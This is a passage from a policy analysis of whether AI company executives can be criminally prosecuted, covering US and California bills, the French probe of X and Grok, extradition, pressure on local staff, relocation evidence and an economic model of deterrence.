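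A narrower bill could base the crime on something a company can measure before training begins, such as its planned computing power, or on defying the regulator's written order. Casar moved in that direction in November by prioritizing a ban on AI that builds better AI. When the sponsors announced the original bill, Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) reported that it was unclear how much support the bill would attract.

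### California's abandoned perjury clause

In 2024, California considered a much more limited form of criminal liability. An early version of Senate Bill 1047, by state senator Scott Wiener, would have required developers of the largest models to certify each year, under penalty of perjury, that they were complying with its safety rules. Critics claimed that developers could go to prison for failing to foresee misuse. Wiener replied that perjury requires knowingly lying and that an honest mistake is not a crime.

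Wiener was right that the clause could have been used only against a person who signed a statement they knew to be false. It would also have helped prosecutors, because a signature identifies the individual responsible. Legislators nevertheless removed it in August 2024, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the whole bill the following month.

Its successor, Senate Bill 53, has applied since 1 January 2026. The largest developers must publish a safety framework and follow it, publish a report when they release a new model, and tell the state about critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days. They may not make materially false statements about catastrophic risks. The maximum penalty is a civil fine of $1 million per violation, which the company pays. Newsom has since signed two more laws on audits and independent safety assessments, according to the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals.

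Managers in California may still be liable under an older criminal law. Since 1991, the state has punished managers who know that a product carries a serious concealed danger and fail to report it to the authorities, normally within 15 days. The danger must threaten death or serious injury and fall within a regulatory agency's powers. Many chatbot harms would fall outside those powers, although the state's growing list of AI safety rules could bring more of them within scope.

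| Measure | Who could face punishment | Mental element | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Food and drug law | Officers with power to prevent the violation | None | Law |
| Computer Fraud and Abuse Act | Anyone, including an executive | Intentional access, for most offences | Law |
| GUARD Act | Anyone who designs or offers the chatbot | Knowledge or recklessness | Bill |
| Hawley-Murphy bill | Operators and developers | Knowledge for operators; "should have known" for developers | Bill |
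| Sanders-Casar bill | Any person or company | Not specified in the sponsors' summary | Bill |
| California's SB 1047 perjury clause | Whoever signed the certificate | Knowing falsehood | Removed in 2024; bill vetoed |
| California's SB 53 | The company, by civil fine | Depends on the duty | Law |

### The image tool in the United States

The TAKE IT DOWN Act, law since 19 May 2025 (Steptoe, 2026), makes it a federal crime to publish sexual images of real people, including deepfakes, without their consent. As in France, making such an image and keeping it private is not a crime under the Act. The Act also requires platforms to remove these images within 48 hours of a report, but a platform that fails to do so faces civil rather than criminal enforcement.

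On day 1 the chief executive has committed no federal crime. From day 10 the chief executive knows what users are doing, but American law generally requires an accomplice to want the crime to succeed, so even the refusal on day 20 may not be enough to make the chief executive an accomplice. The prosecution would need evidence that the company was trying to attract these customers. If the tool posts its pictures directly to a public website, a prosecutor could instead argue that the company is publishing them itself and that the chief executive knowingly keeps this going.

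The risk is much greater if some of the pictures show children. Federal law sets a minimum sentence of five years in prison for anyone who knowingly distributes sexual images of children. A chief executive who keeps the tool online after the safety team's report could hardly deny knowing what it sends out.

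## Reaching executives abroad, and whether companies leave

Most heads of the largest AI companies live in the United States, where Congress has passed none of the bills aimed at them. A country whose residents are harmed by an American product can usually claim the right to try the executive responsible, but it cannot send its police to the United States to arrest them.

Since the *Lotus* case, international law has separated a state's power to apply its laws to acts abroad from its power to enforce them there. In 1926 a French steamer collided with a Turkish ship on the high seas, killing eight people, and Turkey prosecuted the French officer on watch when he reached Constantinople. The Permanent Court of International Justice ruled in 1927 that Turkey could do so, because the collision had taken effect on a Turkish ship. But it also held that a state may not exercise its power on another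 state's territory without permission, so Turkey could not have sent police to arrest the officer in France.

Article 113-2 of France's Penal Code treats an offence as committed in France if any one of its elements occurred there. In an old answer to a question in the Assemblée nationale, the government concluded that French courts could hear a case whenever a website's content was accessible from France. The Cour de cassation narrowed this in 2016, holding that the courts need some further link to France to hear cases about unlawful statements online. X has a Paris office and many French users, and Grok wrote its post about Auschwitz in French, so jurisdiction is one of the easier parts of the case against Musk.

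The United States makes similar claims over foreigners. In January 2012 New Zealand police arrested Kim Dotcom, founder of the file-sharing site Megaupload, because American prosecutors wanted to try him over mass copyright infringement on the site. New Zealand's justice minister approved his extradition in August 2024, more than 12 years later, and Dotcom kept fighting it in court.

### The missed summons in Paris

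Musk and Yaccarino missed their interviews in Paris on 20 April 2026, but this did not break the law because attendance was voluntary, according to Bernama's *France opens judicial probe into Musk and X after interview no-show* (2026). Prosecutors had summoned them as people who had run X in law or in fact (Noude), and had called other employees as witnesses that week (Petrequin, *French prosecutors summon Elon Musk over X’s alleged “complicity”*, 2026). Prosecutors said only that they had "noted the absence of those summoned" and that the investigation would continue (Turki, *Elon Musk skips probe as France investigates X*, 2026).

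By then the US Justice Department had reportedly refused to help, in a letter that the Wall Street Journal obtained and Reuters dated to 17 April. The department rejected several French requests, including efforts to compel interviews with Musk and X executives, according to Brussels Signal's *US Justice Department refuses to help French counterpart investigating X* (2026). The department called the case a "politically charged criminal proceeding" and said France was trying to regulate a public square in a way contrary to the First Amendment, which protects free speech. The Paris prosecutors said they knew nothing of the letter and stressed their independence, according to CP24's *Paris prosecutors reject accusation in rift with Musk over X probe* (2026).

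A treaty between the two countries obliges them to give each other "the widest measure of mutual assistance" in criminal cases, according to U.S. *Senate Treaty Document 106-17*. Such treaties usually let a government refuse if a case is political or would harm its essential interests, which may explain the letter's wording. The free-speech argument has some force against the complaints about X's algorithm and the charge of Holocaust denial, which is legal in the United States, but none against the charges over sexual images of children, which the First Amendment does not protect.

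The refusal does not bind the American states. French authorities had already shared parts of their file with the attorneys general of California and New York, Brussels Signal reported. California's attorney general has also opened an investigation into the Grok images, according to Quartz. Evidence that French police collected in Paris could therefore still reach a prosecutor in the United States, where Musk lives.

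### Warrants

Summoning an executive who stays abroad is easy for a prosecutor but achieves little. An arrest warrant is more serious. French investigating judges can issue one against anyone who is on the run or lives outside France if the offence carries a prison sentence, according to the Conseil constitutionnel's *Commentaire Décision n° 2014-452 QPC du 27 février 2015* (2015). The judge needs evidence as strong as that required to place a suspect under formal investigation.

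A man who had moved abroad argued that it was unfair to issue a warrant merely because of where someone lived. The Conseil constitutionnel, which reviews whether French laws are constitutional, rejected the argument because French police can compel people to appear only if they are in France. The Cour de cassation's *Chambre criminelle — 14 juin 2022* (2022) adds that the warrant must be necessary and proportionate to the offence. If the police cannot find the suspect, the law treats the person as under formal investigation when the judge decides whether to send the case to trial, so an executive cannot stop a French case by staying in Texas.

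Paris prosecutors have used this approach against another technology company. In January 2026 they requested warrants for the managers of Kick, an Australian streaming service, who had not answered a summons over the death of Raphaël Graven. He died during a 12-day broadcast in which other participants abused and humiliated him. The managers were in Australia, according to AFP's *French probe seeks warrants for tech execs over streamer’s death* (2026). Prosecutors were more cautious with Musk. They had not tried to arrest him by May, according to the Wall Street Journal's *Elon Musk summoned to France to face criminal charges*, and no warrant against him has become public since.

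A warrant can go unused until the suspect travels. France issued warrants for Pavel Durov and his brother Nikolay in March 2024, according to Novaya Gazeta Europe's *French authorities issue arrest warrant for Telegram co-founder Nikolay Durov* (2024). Police arrested Pavel five months later when he landed near Paris.

French warrants also work elsewhere in the EU, where courts must normally surrender a suspect within weeks under the European arrest warrant. These courts do not check whether the conduct is also a crime in their own country if the offence carries a maximum sentence of at least three years and is on a list that includes the sexual exploitation of children and computer crime. If a French judge issued such a warrant for Musk, he would risk arrest by visiting the factory that his car company, Tesla, has outside Berlin.

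### Extradition and trial in absence

Extradition from the United States is much harder because the conduct must normally be a serious crime in both countries. This requirement, called dual criminality, is a core element of modern American extradition treaties, according to the U.S. Senate's *Senate Executive Report 106-26*. The American treaty with the Philippines sets a typical threshold, which requires the crime to be punishable by at least a year in prison under both countries' laws, according to an explanation reproduced in Lawphil's *Extradition Treaty with the Philippines*.

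Several of the French charges against Musk would fail this test or come close, and the Holocaust denial charge clearly fails it. Publishing a sexual deepfake is a crime in both countries, but an executive who only knew what users were doing may not be an accomplice under American law. The difference between French and American complicity law could decide an extradition request as well as a trial.

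American citizenship is a smaller obstacle. Under the 1996 extradition treaty, neither country has to extradite its own citizens, but the American government may do so. A French official wrote, in a letter reproduced by Epstein Docs, that the United States regularly extradites Americans to France, while France always refuses to extradite French citizens to the United States. But the US secretary of state makes the final decision, and an administration that will not help arrange an interview is unlikely to extradite Musk.

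A French court can also try an absent defendant. Someone who never learned of the trial can demand a new one after being caught, but someone who received the summons can normally only appeal. American federal courts will not begin a trial without the defendant.

Convicting people in their absence can restrict their travel even if they never go to prison. In November 2009, a Milan court convicted 23 Americans this way over the CIA's 2003 kidnapping of an Egyptian cleric. None served a sentence in an Italian prison, but Portuguese police detained one of them, Sabrina de Sousa, at Lisbon airport six years after the verdict. The head of a global company with a similar conviction would have to plan trips around other countries' extradition treaties for years. That is a real punishment, though much lighter than prison, and it would matter least to an executive who rarely needs to travel abroad.

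Pursuing foreign executives can also provoke retaliation. The Trump administration has imposed visa restrictions on five people it called agents of a "global censorship-industrial complex", as the Journal reported.

### Punishing whoever is in the country

Some governments avoid extradition by threatening employees they can already reach. In December 2004 Delhi police arrested Avnish Bajaj, the chief executive of Baazee.com, an Indian auction site that eBay had bought that year. A student had offered a sexual video of two schoolchildren for sale on the site. Bajaj had gone to Delhi to help the investigation, and he spent several days in custody. In 2012 India's Supreme Court ended the case because prosecutors could not hold Bajaj liable as a director for the company's offence without also charging the company, which they had never done.

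India made this kind of liability systematic in 2021. Social media services with more than five million registered users there must appoint a senior employee who lives in India as chief compliance officer. Officers who fail to ensure that the company exercises due diligence are liable in proceedings over what users post, but they must first be given a chance to be heard.

Russia passed a law in July 2021 requiring foreign internet companies with more than 500,000 daily Russian users to open a local office. That September the authorities demanded that Google and Apple remove an app that told opponents of the government how to vote tactically. According to the Washington Post, agents went to the Moscow home of Google's most senior employee in the country and gave her 24 hours to have the app removed or go to prison. Google moved her to a hotel, where the agents found her again. Both companies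 removed the app on 17 September, the first day of voting.

Brazilian judges have put similar pressure on local staff. In March 2016 police arrested Diego Dzodan, Facebook's vice-president for Latin America, because WhatsApp, which Facebook owned but ran separately, had not handed over messages in a drug case. An appeal judge released him the next day. In August 2024, X said that Alexandre de Moraes, a Supreme Court judge, had threatened to arrest its legal representative unless it blocked certain accounts.

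The usual objection is that these laws punish people who do not control the product. Dzodan could not read WhatsApp's messages, and Felix Somm could not delete files from CompuServe's American servers. Threatening an employee may still work because the head office wants to protect its staff, but that makes the employee more a hostage than an offender. The threat also works equally well for any demand. It could force a company to remove child abuse images, but it also got an opposition app removed during an election.

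Supporters can answer that a country needs somebody to receive its court orders, and that a company earning money there should not be able to ignore them. The EU also requires foreign platforms to name a local representative. This is a good argument for requiring a representative, but not for imprisoning one over decisions made in California. A fairer law would punish representatives only for what they personally control, such as hiding an order from the head office or destroying evidence. It would also require an independent court to approve content removal orders. Neither limit would have helped Google's employee in Moscow, because the courts there do not restrain the security services.

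### The image tool across borders

Suppose the chief executive of the image-tool company lives in California, and French users post pictures of French women. France has jurisdiction, and after the refusal on day 20 a judge could probably find enough evidence for a warrant. The United States would be unlikely to extradite the chief executive, who wanted traffic and not the users' crimes. The company's sales manager in Paris is easy to arrest but has no power to install the fix. French prosecutors would have a case against the manager only if they could show that the manager personally contributed to the offence, for example by advertising the tool to people who wanted such pictures.

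### What counts as leaving

Opponents of personal liability often warn that it will drive technology companies away. This could mean any of four responses, which cost the company and the country very different amounts.

| Response | Who becomes harder to arrest | What the country can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Moving the headquarters | Senior staff who move with it | Prosecute harm on its territory and block the service |
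| Closing the local office | Local employees | Fine the company, seize its assets and block the service |
| Withdrawing the service | Nobody, unless staff leave too | Prosecute what happened before the withdrawal |
| Executives avoiding travel | Those executives | Issue warrants and try them in absence |

Moving the headquarters gives the least protection, because jurisdiction over effects depends on where the service is used. A company that moved from London to Dubai but kept its British users would still have to obey British law. No large technology company is known to have moved its headquarters because its executives faced prosecution. The closest case may be Durov, who left Russia in 2014 after refusing to give the security services data about Ukrainian protesters, though he was an individual founder escaping political pressure rather than a safety law.

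Google, Meta, TikTok and X have kept their European headquarters in Dublin even though Ireland created an offence for senior managers in 2022. This is only weak evidence against the claim that such liability drives companies away, because Ireland's tax rules give them a strong reason to stay and the offence remains untested.

### X leaves Brazil and comes back

X closed its Brazilian office on 17 August 2024, citing the threat to its representative, but kept the service running. On 28 August Moraes gave it 24 hours to name a new representative. X did not, and on 30 August he ordered internet providers to block it nationwide. He had also frozen the Brazilian accounts of Starlink, Musk's satellite internet company, to secure payment of X's fines.

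On 13 September the court took about 18 million reais from the two companies' bank accounts. A week later X reappointed the lawyer who had previously been its representative. It also blocked the disputed accounts and paid the remaining fines, which brought the total to 28.6 million reais (about $5 million). Moraes restored the service on 8 October, 39 days after ordering the block.

When Brazil threatened to arrest an individual, X closed an office but did not obey the country's orders. Brazil then acted against the company itself, and X complied because it was losing millions of users. Many of the accounts covered by the orders belonged to supporters of the former president Jair Bolsonaro, and X's compliance is not evidence that the orders were justified.

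Other courts may be less willing to block an entire service. After Graven's death, the French government asked a Paris court to block all of Kick, but the court refused and ordered narrower measures (Blocman, 2026, *Death of live streamer on kick.com*).

### Services that have blocked British users

Several services have withdrawn from Britain since the Online Safety Act began to apply. The social network Gab blocked British users in March 2025. The video site BitChute did the same in April, and Civitai, a site for sharing AI image models, in July. In February 2026 Pornhub's owner, Aylo, stopped admitting new British visitors in protest at the age-check rules.

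The timing suggests that these companies were mainly avoiding the Act's general duties and fines. The duties on illegal content took effect in March 2025 and those on children's safety in July, whereas section 138 threatens executives only after an order from Ofcom. Personal liability seems to have mattered more to people running small sites alone. In December 2024 the founder of a London cycling forum announced its closure, blaming the cost of compliance and one person's liability for the whole site. A badly drafted law can frighten volunteers like this founder more than it frightens companies with legal departments, although most people would not call such volunteers technology executives.

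None of the largest social networks or AI companies has withdrawn from Britain. WhatsApp and Signal said in 2023 that they would rather leave than weaken their encryption, but both stayed after the Act passed. Companies have an interest in making such threats while a bill is before Parliament, so legislators should give the threats less weight than what companies do after it passes.

A legislature may also want a service to withdraw. When a forum that encouraged suicide blocked British users in July 2025, few people considered it an economic loss. But users can get around a block by disguising their location, and blocking a tool in Britain does not protect British women from pictures that people in other countries make with it.

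### Executives who stay away

Avoiding travel is the response most clearly linked to personal liability. Musk did not go to Paris. The day after Durov's arrest, Chris Pavlovski, chief executive of the video site Rumble, announced that he had "safely departed from Europe". Such trips are easy to cancel, and the company can keep serving customers. But staying away is harder if the executive has factories, investors or family in the country, and a warrant can remain in force after the executive leaves the job that led to it.

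### Research on relocation

No published study appears to measure how many companies move or withdraw because their executives could face prosecution. Research on tax or regulation in general cannot show this, because a company that leaves a country with high taxes and strict rules might have left even without the threat of prison. A good study would need to compare a country that added personal liability, while leaving its fines and duties unchanged, with a similar country that did not add it.

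The closest evidence concerns the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, a 2002 American law that required chief executives to certify their companies' accounts and made knowingly false certification punishable by prison. Joseph Piotroski and Suraj Srinivasan (2008), in *Regulation and Bonding*, found that small foreign companies became less likely to list their shares in New York and more likely to choose London. Large companies did not change where they listed. But the same law required expensive new audits, which cost small companies proportionally more, so the study cannot show that the threat of prison kept any of them away. Listing shares elsewhere is also much easier than moving a business.

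There is better evidence that personal liability makes people refuse jobs. *Does personal liability deter individuals from serving as independent directors?* (Lakshmi Naaraayanan and Kasper Nielsen, 2021) found this effect in India, especially at companies with greater legal risks. But an independent director is a part-time supervisor who loses little by giving up the seat, while a founder with billions of dollars in the company has far more reason to stay.

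## When punishing executives should change what a company spends on safety

People who want to prosecute AI executives usually hope that doing so will make AI companies more careful. Common Dreams' *If AI Commits a Crime, We Already Know Who to Charge* (2026) asks whether executives would add stronger safety measures if they faced prosecution whenever their systems broke the law. Economists have studied similar questions for decades, with oil tankers and chemical plants in mind. A simple model shows what the answer depends on.

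### The company's choice

Suppose a company spends x dollars a year on safety. Its AI system causes harm with probability p(x), and the harm would cost its victims H dollars. Each extra dollar spent on safety lowers p(x), but by less than the one before. The expected total cost to society is x + p(x)·H, which is lowest when the last dollar spent on safety prevents exactly one dollar of expected harm.

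The company pays for the safety measures, but other people suffer the harm. If harm occurs, a regulator collects a fine F from the company with probability q. The company therefore chooses its safety spending x to minimise x + q·p(x)·F, where p(x) is the probability of harm, and stops spending when another dollar would save it less than a dollar in expected fines. This level of spending is best for society if q·F equals the cost of the harm, H, and too low if q·F is less than H.

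This model leaves out customers who will pay for safety. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) models a developer that sells other businesses access to its AI, and finds that some safety spending pays for itself because those businesses will pay more for a safer system. But the people harmed by AI, such as those depicted in sexual deepfakes, are often not the developer's customers.

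### The executive's choice

The person who sets the safety budget has different interests from the company. Suppose the chief executive receives a share s of its profits and, if harm occurs, faces a probability r of conviction. Let J be the penalty in money terms, meaning what the executive would pay to avoid it. The executive then minimises:

s·[x + q·p(x)·F] + r·p(x)·J

Dividing by s gives x + p(x)·[q·F + r·J/s]. The personal penalty therefore has the same effect on safety spending as adding r·J/s to the company's expected fine. Spending reaches the best level for society when r·J = s·(H − q·F).

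By the same reasoning, if a safety fix costs the company c and reduces the probability of harm by d, the executive accepts it when c is less than d·(q·F + r·J/s). The threat of personal punishment changes the decision only if the fix costs more than d·q·F, because the fine alone would justify a cheaper fix.

Suppose H is $900 million and p(x) is 4/(10 + x), with x in millions of dollars. The chance of harm is 40% if the company spends nothing and 20% if it spends $10 million. The best level of spending for society is $50 million. The fine is $400 million, but the regulator collects it only a quarter of the time. The executive's penalty is a prison sentence that he or she would pay $20 million to avoid.

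| Chance of conviction if harm occurs (r) | Spending by an executive with 1% of profits | Chance of harm | Safety spending plus expected harm | Spending by a founder with 20% of profits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (fine alone) | $10 million | 20% | $190 million | $10 million |
| 1% | $12 million | 18% | $176 million | $10 million |
| 10% | $25 million | 12% | $129 million | $11 million |
| 40% | $50 million | 7% | $110 million | $14 million |
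| 80% | $72 million | 5% | $116 million | $17 million |

A 1% chance of conviction has little effect, but a 10% chance more than doubles safety spending. The founder responds much less, because a founder with 20% of the profits gains 20 times as much as the other executive from each dollar the company saves on safety. But a founder with billions of dollars would probably pay far more than $20 million to stay out of prison. A founder willing to pay $400 million would spend as much on safety as the other executive. Prison therefore has an advantage over a fixed personal fine, which a billionaire would hardly notice.

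A much smaller threat can be enough when the fix is cheap. Suppose fixing the image tool would cut usage by 5% and cost the company $10 million in profit. An executive who receives 1% of profits would lose $100,000 by accepting the fix. If it would remove all risk of a $20 million personal penalty, the executive has reason to accept it when the overall chance of conviction without the fix is above one in 200. The founder would lose $2 million, so the chance would have to be above one in ten.

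### When fining the company is not enough

In the example, a fine of $3.6 billion would make q·F equal to H. Shareholders would then want the company to spend $50 million on safety, and could reward the chief executive for doing so. Personal liability adds something only if fines cannot do this.

One reason is that the company may not have enough money to pay the fine. Shavell (1986) explains in *The Judgment Proof Problem* that someone with $30,000 treats a $100,000 liability exactly like a $30,000 one. If the company in the example has only $400 million, raising the fine to $3.6 billion won't make it spend more on safety. Shavell suggests criminal liability as one remedy, because people who would risk their assets may still fear prison, but notes that punishing people is costly for society.

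Another remedy is compulsory insurance, which makes a company pay for the risk in advance through its premiums. Insurance encourages care if the insurer can see what precautions the company takes. Otherwise, a fully insured company may be less careful than one with its own money at stake. A legislature could also require a minimum level of assets, but Shavell (2005) warns in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* that this may shut out small companies whose activities are worthwhile.

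This argument fits the maker of a small undressing app better than it fits the largest AI companies. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) finds that damages of $20 billion would not be very large compared with the assets available to most leading developers. Such companies could pay for most harms short of a catastrophe.

Kraakman (1998), in *Vicarious and Corporate Civil Liability*, summarises a similar argument that he first made in 1984. Making managers liable for ordinary civil wrongs mainly protects victims of companies that cannot pay, because richer companies insure or indemnify their managers. Kraakman calls it a "gatekeeper strategy" when the law blocks indemnification or extends liability to people such as outside directors and accountants. This strategy makes up for weak penalties on the company by threatening people who can stop the wrongdoing if they refuse to cooperate.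 At an AI company, the gatekeeper might be a head of safety who must approve every release.

The law may also cap fines at too low a level, and Segerson and Tietenberg (1992) consider prison a possible second-best solution in that case. But a legislature that can create a prison sentence can usually raise a cap, so this is a weaker reason to punish individuals. The main drawback of a higher fine is that it may discourage the company from looking for wrongdoing, as the legal scholar Jennifer Arlen has argued.

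### When employers cannot punish staff severely enough

A company that pays for all the harm it causes may still be unable to make its employees careful. Polinsky and Shavell (1993), in *Should Employees Be Subject to Fines and Imprisonment*, imagine an employee who could reduce the chance of a $500,000 accident from 4% to 1% by taking care. The effort is equivalent to a $2,000 loss for the employee and reduces the expected harm by $15,000, so it is worthwhile.

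The employer can at most withhold the employee's pay of about $32,000. Taking care costs the employee $2,000 and reduces the chance of losing that pay by three percentage points, which is worth only about $970, so the employee does not take care. If the state can take another $100,000, the employee has about $133,000 at stake. Care is then worth $4,000, so the employee takes it.

The state can threaten a larger penalty than an employer can because people who do not pay a criminal fine may go to jail, so they have a strong reason to borrow the money from friends and relatives. If the largest fine the state can collect is still too small, the state can increase the threat by adding a prison sentence.

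The company must raise the employee's expected pay by about $1,000 to cover the risk of a fine, but its total cost per employee falls from $50,000 to $38,000 because fewer accidents happen. Polinsky and Shavell would reduce the company's liability by the amount of the employee's fine so that it does not pay for the same harm twice.

Their reasoning works well for an engineer who skips a test that the company wants done. It works less well for a chief executive who refuses a fix to increase profits, because the shareholders may approve of the refusal. A founder who controls the shareholder vote has even less to fear from the company's discipline.

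Mullin and Snyder (2009), in *Should Firms be Allowed to Indemnify Their Employees for Sanctions?*, conclude that when a crime benefits the company, punishing the company alone is usually more efficient. But they assume that the company can pay any fine and that the government can set the fine as high as necessary. Their conclusion is therefore a good argument for raising fines on a rich AI company before threatening its executives, but it has little bearing on a company that cannot pay.

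### What weakens the threat

Indemnification reduces J if the penalty is a fine, but not if it is prison. The company can also reduce r by paying for good lawyers. In prominent American fraud trials, legal defense has cost between $15 million and $70 million per senior executive.

Mullin and Snyder defend indemnification because courts sometimes convict innocent people, and without it law-abiding companies would have to pay their staff more to accept that risk. In *Deterring Nuisance Suits through Employee Indemnification* (2010), they add that indemnification gives employees the confidence to fight meritless lawsuits and badly motivated prosecutions.

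They find one good reason to ban companies from reimbursing employees' fines. A prosecutor may offer an employee a lower fine in return for evidence against the company, but the employee gains nothing from the offer if the company will pay the whole fine. This reason is strong for AI companies, whose staff often have the best evidence of who refused a fix. It is a weaker reason to ban companies from paying for lawyers, because innocent executives need lawyers too.

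Insurance can have the same effect as indemnification. German company directors are liable for simple negligence, with no limit on damages, and must prove they were careful. Yet Wagner finds that comprehensive insurance and rare enforcement offset these strict rules.

Some insurers are withdrawing cover for AI risks. Berkley has introduced an "absolute" AI exclusion for several types of policy, including directors' and officers' insurance, according to Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026). Losing this cover exposes both careful and careless executives to legal costs, and matters most at companies that cannot afford to pay those costs themselves.

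An executive who is paid more to accept the risk of conviction still has the same reason to avoid it, because the extra money comes with or without a conviction. When r is 40% in the example, the executive has about a 2.7% chance of conviction each year and would want roughly $530,000 more in pay. Paying the executive in shares, however, does weaken the threat of punishment. Doubling the executive's share of profits to 2% halves the effect of the personal penalty, and safety spending falls from $50 million to $35 million.

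A company can also give legal responsibility to a junior employee. If r falls to zero for the chief executive, safety spending returns to the $10 million that the fine alone would justify. The junior employee then has an 8% chance of conviction each year. Even if they also valued avoiding prison at $20 million, the company could compensate them for that risk with $1.6 million a year, far less than the extra $40 million it would otherwise spend on safety. This supports rules like France's, under which responsibility passes only to someone with the authority and means to carry out the duty.

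Conviction may be unlikely even when the right person is in charge, because blame is hard to trace in a large company and, as Polinsky and Shavell point out, employees may hide what they did. In the model, doubling J makes up for halving r, but longer sentences cannot offset lower odds of conviction indefinitely. Much of the damage to an executive's career and reputation comes from the conviction itself, so a four-year sentence is probably less than twice as frightening as a two-year one.

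### What makes the threat excessive

In the model so far, courts convict only after harm, and an executive can reduce the risk of conviction only by preventing harm. Courts should also consider how careful the executive was. Polinsky and Shavell would punish employees only for negligence, while holding companies strictly liable. Employees have a stronger reason to take proper care if doing so rules out punishment, and if the rule works, the state rarely has to imprison anyone.

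But courts make mistakes, and people who know that an accident happened tend to overestimate how predictable it was. A chief executive may reject 50 false warnings and one correct one, and the jury will hear mainly about the correct one. Polinsky and Shavell recognise that fear of a wrongful conviction can make people too careful or lead them to avoid worthwhile activities. Engert and Goldluecke model managers who choose between risky and safe projects, and conclude that courts should ignore evidence about a manager's care when it is very unreliable. They see this as a reason to impose liability only in egregious cases. Refusing a cheap fix after a clear written warning could be egregious, but failing to foresee a new kind of misuse usually would not be.

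In the numerical example, excessive safety spending costs society little. Raising r from 40% to 80% adds only $6 million to society's total cost, whereas relying on the fine alone adds $80 million. Abandoning a useful product can cost much more. Suppose the product earns $50 million after safety spending and expected fines, and is worth another $200 million to its users. The executive's 1% of the profit is $500,000, but the expected personal penalty when r is 40% is about $530,000, so the executive would cancel the product unless the board offered extra pay for accepting the risk.

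Executives can also spend money on making themselves harder to convict. They might commission long reports, require several signatures for each release or ask outside lawyers to approve a decision they have already made. If such paperwork cuts r from 40% to 20%, safety spending falls from $50 million to $35 million and the chance of harm rises from 6.7% to 8.9%, even though the company looks more careful. Courts can discourage this by asking whether a precaution worked and giving little credit for documents that changed nothing.

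Finally, cautious people may leave the job to bolder ones. A candidate for chief executive might be willing to pay only $2 million to avoid prison, or might think conviction is a tenth as likely as it is. When r is 40%, this candidate would spend about $17 million on safety, and the board would prefer them to a cautious candidate who would spend $50 million. Kraakman describes a similar problem with gatekeepers, whose refusal to help achieves little if wrongdoers can easily find someone more willing.

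Even so, the bolder executive spends more than the $10 million that the fine alone would produce. In this model, hiring bolder people weakens the threat of punishment but doesn't make it counterproductive. In practice, the threat could be counterproductive if the people who left had been careful out of conscience rather than fear, because the company would lose precautions they would have taken without the threat.

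### Catastrophic harm

Punishment after the event works badly for a catastrophe. If H were $900 billion, the executive with 1% of profits would need to face a personal penalty as bad as losing about $22 billion, even with a 40% chance of conviction. No prison sentence is likely to be that bad for them. If the disaster destroyed society, q and r would both be zero, because nobody would be left to collect a fine or hold a trial.

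In *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, Trout (2024) proposes treating AI developers like nuclear power companies, with strict but limited liability and compulsory insurance. Insurers would then have reason to study the risks and monitor developers. This could help with disasters that society survives, but *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (2024) points out that not even governments could pay for the losses in an existential catastrophe.

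Executives would probably die in such a catastrophe too, so they already have a strong personal reason to prevent it. Those who build dangerous systems anyway may think disaster is very unlikely, or expect a rival to build the same system if they stop. The threat of prison after a disaster changes neither belief.

A legislature can instead punish executives for creating the risk. Suppose a company skips a required safety test, which raises the chance of catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points. If prosecutors can act only after a catastrophe, a 40% chance of a $20 million penalty adds only $8,000 to the executive's expected cost. If skipping the test is itself a crime, with the same penalty and a 10% chance of conviction, the expected cost is $2 million, or 250 times as much. An executive who receives 1% of profits would then run any test that cost the company less than $200 million.

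That calculation includes neither the size of the disaster nor its probability, so the threat works even on an executive who considers disaster extremely unlikely. It also applies to every rival the country can prosecute, which partly addresses the fear that a competitor will skip the test.

Deciding what the law should require is hard. Shavell notes that safety regulation works only as well as the rules authorities can devise. If the law makes it a crime to skip a specific test, the offence is easy to prove, but it may protect nobody if the test misses the real danger. A broader crime, such as Italy's offence of endangering people by omitting safety measures, can cover dangers that no test was designed to detect. But judges must then decide how dangerous a system was when it caused no harm, which increases the risk of wrongful convictions.

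*Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025) combines liability with rules that apply before any harm occurs. Developers of systems that are highly autonomous, general and intelligent would be strictly liable for harm, and would have to guarantee that the most dangerous systems were safe and controllable before building them. Strict liability could help with smaller accidents, but only the advance guarantee could prevent a catastrophe that nobody survived. Criminal penalties would suit the clearest breaches of this requirement, such as starting to build without approval or faking a test result, because a court can establish those without estimating the chance of disaster.

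## What is known about the effect on safety spending and conduct

No published study appears to measure whether the threat of prosecuting executives makes AI companies spend more on safety. There has been little to study so far, because no court is known to have convicted the head of a major AI company, Britain's section 99 has applied only since June 2026, and Italy's safety offence took effect in September. AI companies don't publish comparable figures for safety spending, and outsiders would struggle to compile them because training a model to refuse dangerous requests could count as safety work or product development. The best evidence comes from fields where executives have faced personal penalties for longer: workplace safety in South Korea, banking in Britain and company accounts in the United States.

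The threat of punishment could change how much a company spends on safety, how much paperwork it produces and how much harm it causes, but a change in one does not necessarily change the others. A company can spend heavily on documents that protect only its executives. Even useful spending may not reduce total harm, because a safer product attracts more customers. If a company halves its failure rate and usage then triples, harm rises by half. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* allows for this possibility in its model, where it matters most if each use carries some risk that no spending can remove.

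### Workplace deaths in South Korea

South Korea's Serious Accidents Punishment Act is the closest thing to a large-scale test of such liability. It punishes owners and senior managers whose neglect of safety duties causes deaths or injuries, according to KLRI's English text, *Serious Accidents Punishment Act* (2021). If the neglect causes a death, they face at least a year in prison or a fine of up to 1 billion won (about $700,000), according to BizHankook. The Act has applied to companies with 50 or more employees since January 2022 and to those with five or more since January 2024.

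| Year | Deaths in accidents the labour ministry investigated | January to September only |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 644 | 510 |
| 2023 | 598 | 459 |
| 2024 | 589 | 443 |
| 2025 | 605 | 457 |
| 2026 | Not yet available | 366 |

Deaths fell by only 6% between 2022 and 2025. The ministry's series begins in the year the Act took effect, so it cannot show whether anything changed then.

A series based on compensation claims goes back further. Kang (2022), in *Challengeable Legislation Against Fatal Occupational Accidents in Republic of Korea*, gives a rate of 15.56 deaths per 100,000 workers in 2000 and 4.31 in 2021, an average fall of about 6% a year with no such law in force. Kim and Choi put the rate at 3.93 in 2023, a fall of about 4.5% a year under the Act. The death rate kept falling, but no faster than before.

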